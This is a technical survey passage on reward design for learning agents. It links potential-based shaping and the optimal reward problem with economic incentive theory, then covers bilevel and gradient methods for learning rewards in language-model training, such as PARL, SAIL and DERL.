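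The usual remedy is to take the bonus back when the learner leaves. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell worked out the general form, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Let Φ be 2 at M and 0 elsewhere. Entering M then adds 1.98 and leaving it subtracts 2, whether the learner finishes or goes back. The one-step planner still prefers B to A (1.98 against 1), and then finishing to returning (8 against −2). For the full planner, a round trip is now worth 1.98 − 0.99 × 2 = 0, so it finishes too, and both planners earn the designer 10.

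Singh and colleagues argue that potential-based shaping, which never changes which policy is best, can't always replace reward distortions, for two reasons. First, for a learner like the one in Hungry-Thirsty, this kind of shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates of the return, which experience gradually overwrites. The effect of a shaping bonus for opening boxes might have faded before any food appeared. Second, some learners can't reach the best policy at all. The bird that couldn't see its worm was already following the best plan according to its own mistaken model, so it needed a lasting change in what it was trying to do.

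Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward only what they want achieved. Barto and his co-workers on the optimal reward problem still consider this sound advice for a designer who adds rewards by hand on a hunch, but they note that a search can find rewards that contain useful knowledge and improve the final score. Such a search tests each candidate on the designer's own measure. It would have rejected the bonus of 2 if it used the full planner, because the bonus scored 0, but would have accepted it if it used the one-step planner. The designer could not then have told from the result that the same reward would fail with a better planner.

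### Whether the search is worth its cost

Finding a good reward takes computation that the designer could have spent on the learner instead. Testing each of 3,240 rewards for one 75,000-step lifetime takes 243 million steps. The Hungry-Thirsty search needed more because it also varied the environment and the learner's settings. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) therefore distinguish two claims in *Strong Mitigation*.

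Weak mitigation means that, with the same learner and environment, the best reward in the search space gives a strictly higher score on the designer's measure than the designer's own reward does. This definition ignores the resources needed to find the better reward. All the results above show weak mitigation, except those of Liu and colleagues, who did account for these resources.

Strong mitigation means that looking for a better reward is a better use of limited resources than more planning with the designer's reward. Let τ be the resource limit, such as the computing time allowed per decision. One type of learner uses all of τ to plan with the designer's reward. Another uses part of τ to improve its reward and the rest to plan with it. Strong mitigation holds if the best learner of the second type scores higher than the best of the first.

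Bratman and colleagues tested this on a slightly larger foraging grid, with learners that adjusted their own rewards while they acted. With less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, learners did better if they planned less deeply and used the remaining time to adjust their rewards. With more time, they did better if they used all of it to plan, and a learner that could plan 11 steps ahead with the designer's reward behaved optimally.

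In another experiment, the learners played Othello, a board game with about 10²⁸ positions, against a fixed opponent. Each learner planned by simulating possible continuations, and the reward was a weighted count of pieces, with a separate weight for each square. At the largest planning settings, learning the reward nearly doubled the time per decision, but a player that learned its reward still did better than a conventional one given the same amount of time.

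This comparison accounts for computing time but not for experience. Over 30,000 games, only one player learned from its results, so some of its advantage might come simply from having learned something. A conventional player could use the same games to learn how to evaluate the positions at which its planning stops. Sorg compared this approach with learning a reward in several environments, including Othello, and found that learning a reward worked better.

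Weak mitigation can be enough in practice if the designer will use the reward for a long time, because the effort of searching for it is then spread over many decisions. Recent work still uses the same two-level structure. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy on one set of environments and chooses the shaping that makes it perform best in new ones. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses language models to write the candidate rewards, and the best candidates generally outperform the original reward.

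All these methods need a way to score behaviour before the search begins. Bratman and colleagues point out that the optimal reward problem takes the designer's own reward as known, unlike methods that try to infer it from people's answers or actions. That reward is easy to specify when the aim is to count worms or win at Othello. For a task like writing helpful answers, the measure has to come from people's judgements, and the designer may have to fit a model to them after all. LEARN-Opt, the system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, instead generates its own measure for choosing between rewards. Either way, the search can't correct a mistake in the measure, because it keeps whichever reward scores highest on it.

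## What economic models of incentives add

An employer who designs a pay scheme faces much the same choice as a designer who writes a reward function. The scheme that most closely matches the employer's wishes may not produce the best results. In the optimal reward problem, rewarding something other than the goal helps because the learner is limited. Economists have found two more reasons to do this, which apply even if the employee calculates perfectly: part of what the employer wants may be impossible to measure, and competitors may react to the employee's incentives.

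### The principal-agent problem

In economics, a principal is someone who hires an agent to act for them but can't observe what the agent does. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) sets out the standard model. The agent chooses effort e, which produces output y = e + noise. The principal owns the output and pays a wage of s + b·y, where s is a fixed salary and b is the agent's share of each extra unit of output. Effort costs the agent c(e), and each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before, so the agent stops when the next unit would cost more than b.

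If b were 1, the agent would receive the principal's entire payoff, less a fixed fee, and would work exactly as hard as the principal could wish. But the agent would also bear all the risk. The rate that is best for the two parties together is

b* = 1 / (1 + r σ² c″),

where r is the agent's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the noise, and c″ is how fast the cost of an extra unit of effort rises. If all three are 1, the best rate is 1/2. The agent should receive the full payoff only if there is no noise or the agent doesn't mind risk.

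Here the agent still benefits from whatever benefits the principal, only less strongly. The problem is worse when nobody can write an enforceable contract on y, which is common because y stands for everything the principal cares about apart from wages. The contract then has to use some other measure. Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" collects examples of what goes wrong, and Gibbons adds more. The food company Heinz gave division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from one year to the next. The managers produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying early for services, at some cost to the company.

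### How much a distorted measure costs

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. The effect of distortion alone can be derived by assuming that the agent is indifferent to risk. Let e now be a list of efforts on several tasks. The principal's value is f·e (with two tasks, f₁e₁ + f₂e₂), the measure is g·e, and effort costs the agent |e|²/2, half the sum of the squared efforts. The principal can pay only for the measure, at a rate b.

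1. The agent maximises b(g·e) − |e|²/2 and so chooses e = b·g.
2. The surplus, which is the value produced minus the cost of effort, is then b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2. The wage drops out because it only moves money from one party to the other.
3. The surplus is highest at b* = f·g / |g|², where it equals (f·g)² / (2|g|²).
4. If the principal could pay for f·e directly, the surplus would be |f|²/2. The share of this that the measure achieves is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between f and g.

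| Value f | Measure g | Best rate | Efforts | Surplus | Possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (10, 0) | 1/10 | (1, 0) | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1/2 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 |

In the top row, the tasks are equally valuable but the measure covers only the first. The agent puts no effort into the second task, whatever the rate of pay. Doubling the rate would double the effort on the first task, but that effort would then cost as much as it was worth, leaving no surplus. The second row differs only in the units of the measure. In the third, half of the agent's effort goes to a worthless task, so the principal does best to halve the rate.

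As Gibbons explains, Baker used this model in 2000 to correct the idea that a measure is good if it correlates highly with what the principal wants. A company's accounting earnings and its share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both, yet a bonus based on earnings gives a manager no reason to care about the long term. A measure is valuable if it leads the agent to do valuable things. The same caution applies to judging a reward model by its ranking accuracy on existing answers.

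Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the angle between f and g gives the right answer only if the tasks are equally costly and independent. In the third row of the table, a measure that counts both tasks achieves half of the possible surplus. Now suppose that work on either task makes the other easier, so that effort costs e₁² − e₁e₂ + e₂². Even a principal who could dictate every action would then want some effort on the worthless task, because it makes the valuable one easier. The same measure now achieves three quarters of the possible surplus, although only the agent's effort costs have changed.

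Budde also compares this distorted measure with one that counts only the valuable task and has the same signal-to-noise ratio. If the agent is risk-averse enough, the distorted measure is better because the agent responds to it more strongly, so a smaller and less risky bonus is enough.

### When one task is hard to measure

In the derivation above, paying for one task doesn't reduce effort on the other. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study tasks that compete for the agent's attention. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but miss curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write and speak well. Teachers will put some effort into these without a bonus, but less if the school pays for test scores.

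If nobody can measure the second task and the agent is indifferent to risk, the best pay rate for the first is

rate = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂.

- B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of each task.
- C₁₂ is how much a unit of one task raises the cost of the next unit of the other.
- C₂₂ is how much a unit of the second task raises the cost of the next unit of that same task.

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of the second task that the agent drops for each extra unit of the first. The best rate is therefore the value of the measured task minus the value of the second task it displaces.

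Suppose a unit of either kind of teaching is worth 1 to the school. If the school could measure both, the best pay rate for each would be 1. If it can measure only basic skills, and each extra unit displaces half a unit of other teaching, the best rate for basic skills falls to 0.5. If the other teaching is worth 3 instead, the best rate is −0.5, so the school should pay teachers less when scores rise, even though it wants higher scores. If both are worth 1 again, but an extra unit of one leads to half a unit more of the other, the best rate is 1.5. The school values basic skills equally in all four cases, so you can't infer that value from the pay rate alone.

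Noise in the test scores makes the best rate smaller still if teachers dislike risk. But Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best incentive can be none at all even when risk doesn't matter. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure the builder's care. The builder is happy to work, say, 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how much of that time goes to speed or care, so on a fixed wage will divide it as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, makes the builder earn more from an hour spent on speed than from an hour spent on care, so the builder spends every hour on speed. If careless work is worthless, any such bonus is worse than none. This sudden switch depends on the builder being completely indifferent between the tasks. A builder who took some pride in careful work might not respond to a tiny bonus.

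Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains as evidence. Franchisees, who own their restaurants' long-term value, kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales. Managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chains typically got no bonus for sales or profit. According to the theory, a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure and belongs to the company. This would explain the pattern, but so might other differences between franchisees and employees.

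The principal can also look for an agent with different goals instead of weakening the incentive. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) models a company that cares about both profit and social impact, which is harder to measure. The manager divides a fixed budget between the two and is the only one who knows how productive each would be. A strong bonus for profit makes the manager act on this knowledge but also draws too much money towards profit. A strong bonus for impact would lead the manager to improve measured impact at the expense of actual impact. The company does best by hiring a manager who values impact more than it does and paying that manager a strong bonus for profit.

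The company does not care mostly about profit, as the bonus alone would suggest, or mostly about impact, as the manager's views alone would suggest. The manager's bias is useful only because the company can't observe both the productivity of each activity and the manager's decision. If it could, any bias would reduce value, and a large enough bias does so even when it can't.

### Giving an agent a different goal because others will react

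Sorg's argument that an unlimited learner can't gain from a different reward assumes that nothing in the environment responds to the choice of reward, but competing firms respond to each other's incentives. In 1985 the economist John Vickers showed that an owner who wants only profit may earn more by having a manager who pursues something else, an idea now known as strategic delegation. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, analyze the case where the owner rewards sales revenue as well as profit.

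Two firms sell the same product. The price is a − Q, where Q is their total output, and each unit costs c to make. Each firm's owner tells its manager to maximise α × profit + (1 − α) × revenue. Costs reduce profit but not revenue, so the manager acts as if a unit cost only αc. The managers know each other's incentives and choose their outputs at the same time. The table shows the results for a = 160 and c = 40.

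| Who rewards sales | α | Outputs | Price | Profits | Profits as a share of (a − c)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner | 1 and 1 | 40 and 40 | 80 | 1,600 each | 1/9 each |
| Only the first | 0.25 and 1 | 60 and 30 | 70 | 1,800 and 900 | 1/8 and 1/16 |
| Both owners | 0.4 and 0.4 | 48 and 48 | 64 | 1,152 each | 2/25 each |

In the middle row, the first owner's gain comes entirely from the other manager's reaction. If the rival had kept its output at 40, the first firm would have earned only 1,200 by producing 60. But the rival's manager knows that the first manager will sell aggressively, and cuts output to 30. The owner couldn't get the same result by announcing an output of 60. The rival wouldn't believe the announcement, because once it was producing 30, the first firm's most profitable output would be 45. The rival believes the manager will produce 60 because the manager's goal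 is different from the owner's.

Neither manager in this example is limited in planning or knowledge. An agent without these limits can therefore serve a principal better by pursuing a different goal from the principal's, as long as others know about that goal and respond to it.

When both owners reward their managers for something other than profit alone, both earn less than if neither had. Yet if only one owner went back to rewarding profit alone, that owner would earn 1,024 instead of 1,152. *Our product is unique* (Buchen, Hartmann and Palermo, 2021) finds an exception in a related model where each manager underestimates how similar the two products are. If the products are close substitutes and one is sufficiently better than the other, the firm with the better product gains even when both firms delegate.

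The type of competition matters even more. When firms with somewhat different products compete on price, Fershtman and Judd find that owners should pay managers to keep sales low, because a manager who has a reason to charge high prices encourages the rival to charge more too. Owners want profit under either type of competition, but the best distortion of managers' incentives reverses direction.

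### Designs that depend on an exact prediction

In all these models, the principal has to predict how the agent will respond. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, study what happens if the prediction is slightly wrong. A leader adds rewards to certain states of an environment, within a budget, and a follower then chooses a policy. In their main application, the leader defends a computer network by placing decoys to mislead an attacker.

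In one example, the attacker has time either to go to a target worth 3 or to pass a decoy on the way to a target worth 2. The defender has a budget of 1 and scores 1 if the attacker visits the decoy. If the defender puts the entire budget on the decoy, both routes are worth 3 to the attacker. The usual calculation assumes that the attacker resolves ties in the defender's favour, so it gives this design a score of 1. But the defender scores 0 if the attacker goes to the target worth 3 instead. With a budget of 1.2, the defender could make the decoy route worth 3.2, and the attacker would prefer it.

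Wu and colleagues look for a design that would still be optimal if the added rewards were all slightly different. The margin is the largest total change in those rewards that the design can tolerate. They prove that a design with a positive margin protects the leader in three ways.

- The leader gets the best possible payoff however the follower resolves ties.
- The payoff stays the same if the follower misperceives the added rewards by a total of less than the margin.
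- If the follower is not fully rational, the leader still gets at least a share 1 − 2τ ln(n) / (Δ(1 − γ)) of the best payoff. Here τ measures how random the follower's choices are, n is the number of actions, γ is the discount factor, and Δ is the gap in the follower's payoff between its best policy and the best of the non-optimal policies that involve no randomness.

With four actions, γ = 0.9 and Δ = 1, the last guarantee is 97% of the best payoff at τ = 0.001 and 72% at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.1 the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. A design with a positive margin exists if and only if the leader can achieve the best payoff without using the whole budget.

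In a simulated attack on a network, the standard design and the robust one both had a predicted score of 0.655. When the attacker resolved ties against the defender, the standard design scored 0.248 and the robust one still scored 0.655. Against an attacker who chose slightly at random (τ = 0.01), the standard design scored 0.446 and the robust one 0.655. On a 10 × 10 grid, however, the standard design lost almost nothing from unfavourable ties, so the loss from such ties varies a lot between environments.

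A margin protects against small errors about the follower. It wouldn't help in the earlier example of the one-step planner and the full planner, because no single bonus size works for both. The guarantees also assume that the leader wants the follower to reach the same states where the leader can add reward. Wu and colleagues show that if the leader cares about some other state, a design with a positive margin can still score 1 or 0 depending on how the follower breaks a tie. They offer a stricter condition that restores the guarantees but leave open when a design can meet it.

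### Where trained models differ from employees

Wu and colleagues note that reward design usually involves neither hidden actions nor private information, the two standard difficulties in principal-agent problems. A designer can record everything a language model writes. But the designer may still not know how good an answer is, and faulty measures of outcomes occur in AI training, so the results about hard-to-measure tasks remain relevant.

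A trained model also doesn't negotiate a wage. In the standard economic model, the agent gets less than the full payoff because a risk-averse employee would demand extra money to accept the uncertainty. That reason doesn't apply in training, because the designer gives up nothing by giving reward and the trained model can't turn down the job. The designer can't run out of reward either, which should make it easier to leave a margin. The lack of wage bargaining also removes an objection to strategic delegation. *Managerial Delegation Theory Revisited* (Fanti, Gori and Sodini, 2017) shows that the classic results may fail if owners and managers negotiate over pay.

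The KL penalty in RLHF is a partial counterpart to the cost of effort. Suppose a policy's outputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, and training can only move their mean from 0 to some point m. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then |m|²/2. If the reward for an output x is b(g·x) and the penalty has weight β, the best mean is m = (b/β)g. This is the agent's choice in Baker's problem with b/β in place of b, so behaviour again moves in the direction of the measure.

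But the surplus has to include effort because it is a real loss to the employee, whereas the designer chooses the KL penalty and can leave it out of the outer objective U. If U is just f·m, it keeps rising with b/β as long as f·g is positive, and the formula for the best pay rate no longer applies. A designer would still have a reason to limit b/β, because a measure that agrees with the goal near the starting policy may not agree with it further away.

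The biggest difference between employees and models is that employees have goals of their own, and pay only gives them another reason to act. If a school stops paying for test scores, its teachers can go back to teaching as they did before. Training changes the policy itself, so the new behaviour continues after the rewards stop. Holmstrom and Milgrom can assume that teachers will do some unmeasured work because they like it. A model does unmeasured things well only if its earlier training taught it to, and further training on a narrow measure can undo that.

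A model in training learns from the rewards its behavior receives, not by reading the reward function and working out the best response. A large bonus for something the policy never tries therefore has no effect on training, whereas an employee who saw the same bonus in a contract could respond to it the same day.

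## How a reward is trained through the policy it produces

Singh and colleagues could try thousands of rewards because a whole lifetime in a small grid takes little computing time. A designer can't do that when one training run takes hours, or when the reward is a neural network with millions of parameters. The designer then has to learn more from each run than which candidate did best. Researchers use four kinds of method, two of which calculate a gradient, the direction of change in the reward's parameters that improves U fastest.

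| Method | What it uses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Search over candidates | The final score of each trained policy | Every candidate needs a training run |
| Gradient through the learner's updates | The formula for each training step | It usually covers only a few steps |
| Implicit gradient | The conditions that a fully trained policy satisfies | Training has to finish, and the exact calculation is expensive |
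| Score-function update | Final scores, and a model that proposes rewards | Each training run yields only one number |

### Searching over candidate rewards

The simplest approach is still to train a policy on each candidate reward and keep the reward that produces the best policy. Language models have made this more practical because they can write the candidates. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, asked the language model Kimi K2 for ten Python reward functions at a time. They added each one to three fixed rewards for correct answers and correct formatting, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the sum for 500 steps, using grade-school maths questions from the GSM8K dataset. Kimi K2 then received a ranked list of the candidates and their scores and wrote ten more. Five rounds took about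 40 hours on one graphics card.

The candidates' average F1 score rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the last. The best combination of candidates reached 0.795 (66% of answers correct), compared with 0.609 for the three fixed rewards alone. Five candidates picked at random brought the score down to 0.047. Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that the feedback between rounds produced the gain. But the random draw shows only that selection matters. Picking the best of fifty rewards written without feedback might have worked just as well. They also ranked the candidates on the same test questions they used for the final result, which inflates the winner's score, though probably not by enough to explain a gap of 0.19.

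### Gradients through the learner's updates

If the designer knows the formula for the learner's updates, calculus can replace some of the trial and error. Suppose a learner chooses between answers A and B, and picks A with probability p = sigmoid(θ). At θ = 0 it picks each answer half the time. A policy gradient step of size 1 adds p(1 − p)(r(A) − r(B)) to θ. If both rewards start at 0, raising r(A) by 1 moves θ to 0.25 and p to 56%. If A is worth 1 more than B to the designer, U rises by 0.06. The same calculation works for millions of reward parameters at once, and gives each parameter's effect on U without a separate run.

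*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) applied this idea to learners that plan a few steps ahead. Planning turns a reward function into a value for each action. Sorg and colleagues calculated how each reward parameter affects those values, using a procedure much like planning, and adjusted the reward while the learner was acting. They tested the method on the bird that looks for worms. Again, only birds that couldn't plan far enough ahead to reach every worm gained from a new reward. When the reward had a separate parameter for every combination of observation and action, they all approached the best possible result.

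Even birds whose map left out the walls between the corridors eventually foraged optimally, though learning took more than ten times as long. Sorg and colleagues prove that a reward this detailed can make a planner follow any policy it could have followed without planning, however wrong its model of the world is. The reward is then another way to specify a policy. With a planning depth of 0, their method is an ordinary policy gradient algorithm.

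*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the approach to learners that improve by policy gradient, and tested it on Atari games and simulated robot tasks. The learner receives the task's own reward plus a learned reward, and the designer's algorithm adjusts the learned reward to increase how much task reward the learner gets.

Differentiating through updates works best over short stretches of training, because the calculation has to follow every step. But a short stretch can miss the later benefits that make a reward worth changing. In Sorg's fishing example, the learner needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, so a gradient covering only the next ten updates would have missed the advantage of a reward that discourages eating the bait.

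### The gradient at a fully trained policy

An implicit gradient ignores the path of training and uses only its end point. Let J(θ, ν) be the expected reward of a policy with parameters θ under a reward with parameters ν. At the best policy, no small change in θ improves J, so the slope of J in θ is zero. If the designer changes ν a little, θ has to move to a point where the slope is zero again. The size of that move is

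dθ*/dν = −(∂²J/∂θ²)⁻¹ · ∂²J/∂θ∂ν.

The last factor measures how much the change in reward changes the gradient of J with respect to θ, and the inverse determines how far the policy must move to bring that gradient back to zero. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula for reinforcement learning from human preferences. The formula requires a single best policy for each reward. It also requires the Hessian matrix ∂²J/∂θ², which has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters.

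Penalty methods avoid the Hessian by training a second policy, which receives the same reward plus a small bonus for U. If a behaviour is more common in the second policy than in the first, rewarding it more would improve U. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that updates the reward and the policies together, instead of retraining the policies after each change in the reward. In tests on a grid and on a small language model that learned to write happy tweets, the method found substantially better solutions than comparable methods.

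They also bound the number of samples needed to bring the squared slope of U below a tolerance ε. If the learner gets a fixed bonus for keeping its policy random, the bound grows as 1/ε³, so halving the tolerance requires 8 times as many samples. Without the bonus, it grows as 1/ε¹⁰, and halving the tolerance requires about 1,000 times as many. Both bounds guarantee only a reward that small changes no longer improve, which may not be the best reward overall.

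### The covariance gradient

Language models trained with a KL penalty allow a much simpler calculation, because the best policy has a known formula. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, give it as

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here y is an answer to a particular prompt, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, β is the weight of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by β, training multiplies the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by about 2.7.

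Let U(y) be the value of answer y to the designer, E the average over the policy's answers, and ∇ the gradient with respect to the reward's parameters. The effect of these parameters on E[U(y)] follows in three steps.

1. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives ∇log π(y) = (∇r(y) − E[∇r]) / β. The term E[∇r] comes from Z.
2. The gradient of any average over the policy's answers is ∇E[U] = E[U · ∇log π].
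3. Substituting the expression from step 1 gives ∇E[U] = (E[U · ∇r] − E[U] · E[∇r]) / β, which is

∇E[U] = Cov(U, ∇r) / β.

The designer should therefore increase the parameters that raise the reward of better-than-average answers. If every answer has a separate score, the gradient for the score of y is π(y) · (U(y) − E[U]) / β. The score rises if y is better than the policy's average, and it changes faster if the policy gives y often.

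This rule can reverse people's preferences in a single step. Suppose β is 1, all scores start at 0, and the reference model gives three answers with the probabilities in the table. The average of U is then 2.58.

| Answer | U | Probability | Score after one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 60% | +0.25 |
| B | 2 | 39% | −0.23 |
| C | 0 | 1% | −0.03 |

The new reward ranks C above B, although B is far better. B is slightly worse than average and very common, so lowering its score moves the policy a lot towards A. C is awful but so rare that lowering its score has almost no effect. The step raises the average of U to 2.69, as intended.

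Label fitting would treat B and C very differently. If labellers prefer B to C 88% of the time and the reward predicts 50%, a fitting step on that pair raises B's score and lowers C's by 0.38 each. In general, if people choose a over b with frequency q and the reward predicts p, the average step on the pair is

(q − p) · (∇r(a) − ∇r(b)).

The covariance gradient is also an average over pairs of answers, with each pair contributing

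(U(a) − U(b)) / 2β · (∇r(a) − ∇r(b)).

Label fitting and the covariance gradient both push the scores of a better and a worse answer apart. Label fitting stops when the prediction matches the labels, whereas the covariance gradient keeps pushing however large the gap is. Label fitting also uses pairs that somebody has labelled, while the covariance gradient uses pairs from the policy trained on r.

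*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* extends this approach to tasks with many steps. Its method replaces ∇r with the discounted sum of ∇r over the remaining steps, and estimates that sum the way a learner estimates future reward. The method needs no Hessian. Its bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε³ for the best earlier bound.

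### What the ideal reward looks like

Because the covariance gradient never reaches zero, there may be no best reward. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equally often, and β is 1. The policy's average value is 2.64 with r = U, 2.87 with r = 2U, and 2.99 with r = 5U. Larger multiples bring the average closer to 3, but it never reaches 3.

Designers therefore have to restrict the reward. Sorg and colleagues kept every reward parameter between −1 and 1, and Chakraborty and colleagues allow an extra term in the outer objective to do this. GRPO, as usually implemented, divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, so multiplying every reward by the same number has no effect.

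The designer can also apply the KL penalty to the outer objective, and so judge the policy by E[U] − β · KL. The gradient is then

Cov(U − r, ∇r) / β.

If every answer can have its own score, this is zero only when U − r is the same for all answers to a prompt. The ideal reward is therefore

r(y) = U(y) + a constant for each prompt.

The learner and the designer are now solving the same problem, so no other reward can do better. The reversal of B and C in the earlier example would disappear, but slowly, because C's score changes in proportion to C's probability, which is tiny. A designer who stopped the search early could end up with a reward that still ranked C above B.

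If the outer penalty has a different weight, β′, the ideal reward is (β/β′) · U plus a constant. With β = 1 and β′ = 0.1, it is ten times U plus a constant. This reward ranks all answers correctly, but a reader who treated its scores as Bradley-Terry scores would greatly overestimate how consistently people prefer one answer to another.

*From Data to Rewards* derives a similar result for a model that predicts numbers. The model's reward is a bonus for randomness, weighted by λ, minus w times the squared distance between its prediction and the observed number. If the data have variance σ², they are most probable under the trained model when w = λ/(2σ²). Doubling λ therefore doubles the ideal w, even though the data and the designer's aim stay the same.

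If the penalties match, training runs to completion, and the reward can take any form, then searching for a reward by the results of the policy it produces recovers U. If distorting the reward helps in practice, it must be because at least one of these conditions fails.

- **Training is limited.** The formula for the best policy doesn't describe a learner that stops early or can't represent that policy. The learners in Hungry-Thirsty and the bird with a short planning depth are examples.
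- **The reward class is limited.** If no available reward equals U plus a constant, the search picks the one whose policy is closest to the ideal policy. That reward tends to be accurate for answers the policy often gives, and it can be badly wrong about the others.
- **The objectives don't match.** For example, the designer might count a maths problem as solved if any of ten attempts is correct. A reward that encourages varied attempts could then beat one that simply pays for correct answers.

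### Predicting preferences on the policy's own answers

Many two-level methods for human feedback use this mathematics for a different purpose. In *PARL*, as in the hypergradient method, the outer level fits the reward to people's choices between behaviours of the trained policy. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that standard RLHF ignores how changing the reward changes the policy, and therefore the pairs of behaviours people judge. Their gradient has one term for fitting the current labels and another for the change in the pairs. On simulated robot tasks, the method needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier ones.

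The outer objective still measures prediction, though, so a worse policy can score higher if labellers' choices between its answers are easier to predict. Suppose one policy always gives excellent answers that labellers can't tell apart. No reward can predict those choices better than 50%, so the average log-probability of the labels is at most −0.69. Another policy gives excellent answers half of the time and terrible ones otherwise. In half of the comparisons, one answer is excellent and the other terrible, and the reward can predict the choice almost perfectly, so the average can be as high as about −0.35. The inner level limits this effect, because training on an accurate reward makes terrible answers rarer, but the outer objective doesn't directly reward good answers.

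*SAIL* (2024) simplifies the two-level problem for language models. The formula for the best policy also works in reverse, so a policy determines the reward for which it is optimal. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) writes out the substitution:

r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π_start(y) ) + a constant for each prompt,

where π_start is the model before this training. The constant cancels in comparisons, so the predicted probability that people prefer a to b depends only on the policy. For example, if β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of a and halved that of b, the difference in reward is log 4, and the prediction is 80%. The designer can then adjust the policy directly until it predicts people's choices, without training a separate reward model.

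Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same substitution on a fixed set of comparisons, whereas SAIL draws the answers from the current policy. SAIL's three variants won more comparisons than DPO in tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters. A method by Wu, Qian and colleagues extends SAIL from pairs to ranked lists of answers.

SAIL's substitution assumes that the policy is already the best one for its reward, so the method cannot benefit from a reward that helps a limited learner by compensating for incomplete training. The 2026 hypergradient method keeps the reward and the policy separate. Like PARL, it predicts preferences, but its gradient would work with other outer objectives, and Zeng and colleagues state their version of the problem for any smooth function of the reward and the policy. Whether such a method counts as outcome training depends on the outer objective the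 designer chooses.

### Training a model to write reward formulas

Gradients of this kind don't work if the reward is a piece of code, because there is no small change between one formula and the next. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, instead train a language model to write better reward formulas. Their method, DERL, treats each formula as an action and the success of the policy trained on it as the reward for that action. If v(φ) is the success of the policy trained on formula φ, the gradient for the writer is

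E[ v(φ) · ∇log(probability of writing φ) ].

This is a score-function update. It makes formulas with above-average results more likely, and it needs only each policy's final score, not the details of its training.

The writer is a small model with half a billion parameters, and it can only combine a few ready-made signals with numbers and arithmetic. For ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks, one signal is 1 if the policy completes the task and 0 otherwise. Three others give the average score of its steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt, where a simple rule scores each step. One formula that the writer produced was

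success + first × middle / 2 − last / 3.

A successful attempt with step scores of 0.5, 1 and 0 in the three parts earns 1 + 0.25 − 0 = 1.25. The last term lowers the reward when steps near the end score well.

In each round, the writer produces eight formulas, and each one trains a separate policy by GRPO on 80% of the training tasks. The policy's performance on the remaining 20% gives the formula's score v, and a formula that fails to run gets 0. In DERL-base, every policy starts from the same model, and the search produces one formula. In DERL-full, each round starts from the previous round's best policy, so the search produces a sequence of formulas for successive stages of training. In both cases, Cheng and colleagues then train a fresh policy with the chosen rewards and test it on tasks not used in the search.

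The table shows the percentage of test tasks the policies solved. The policies have 1.5 billion parameters for ALFWorld and for ScienceWorld, a game of simple science experiments. They have 3 billion for MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new types of task | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new types of task | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
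| Success only | 76.6 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 | 59.1 |
| Average of all signals | 88.1 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 18.0 | 54.9 |
| DERL-base | 91.0 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 | 60.5 |
| DERL-full | 91.8 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 | 60.9 |

On familiar ALFWorld tasks, most of the gain comes from using the extra signals at all, and the confidence intervals for DERL-base and the simple average overlap. On new types of task, DERL-base more than doubles the success rate of either simple reward. It also beats the best earlier method, which adds a hand-designed reward for good steps and solves 56.3% of the new tasks. On ScienceWorld, DERL-full's success rate jumps to 98.2% on familiar tasks but barely improves on new ones, so the staged rewards may have taught the policy much that was specific to the training tasks.

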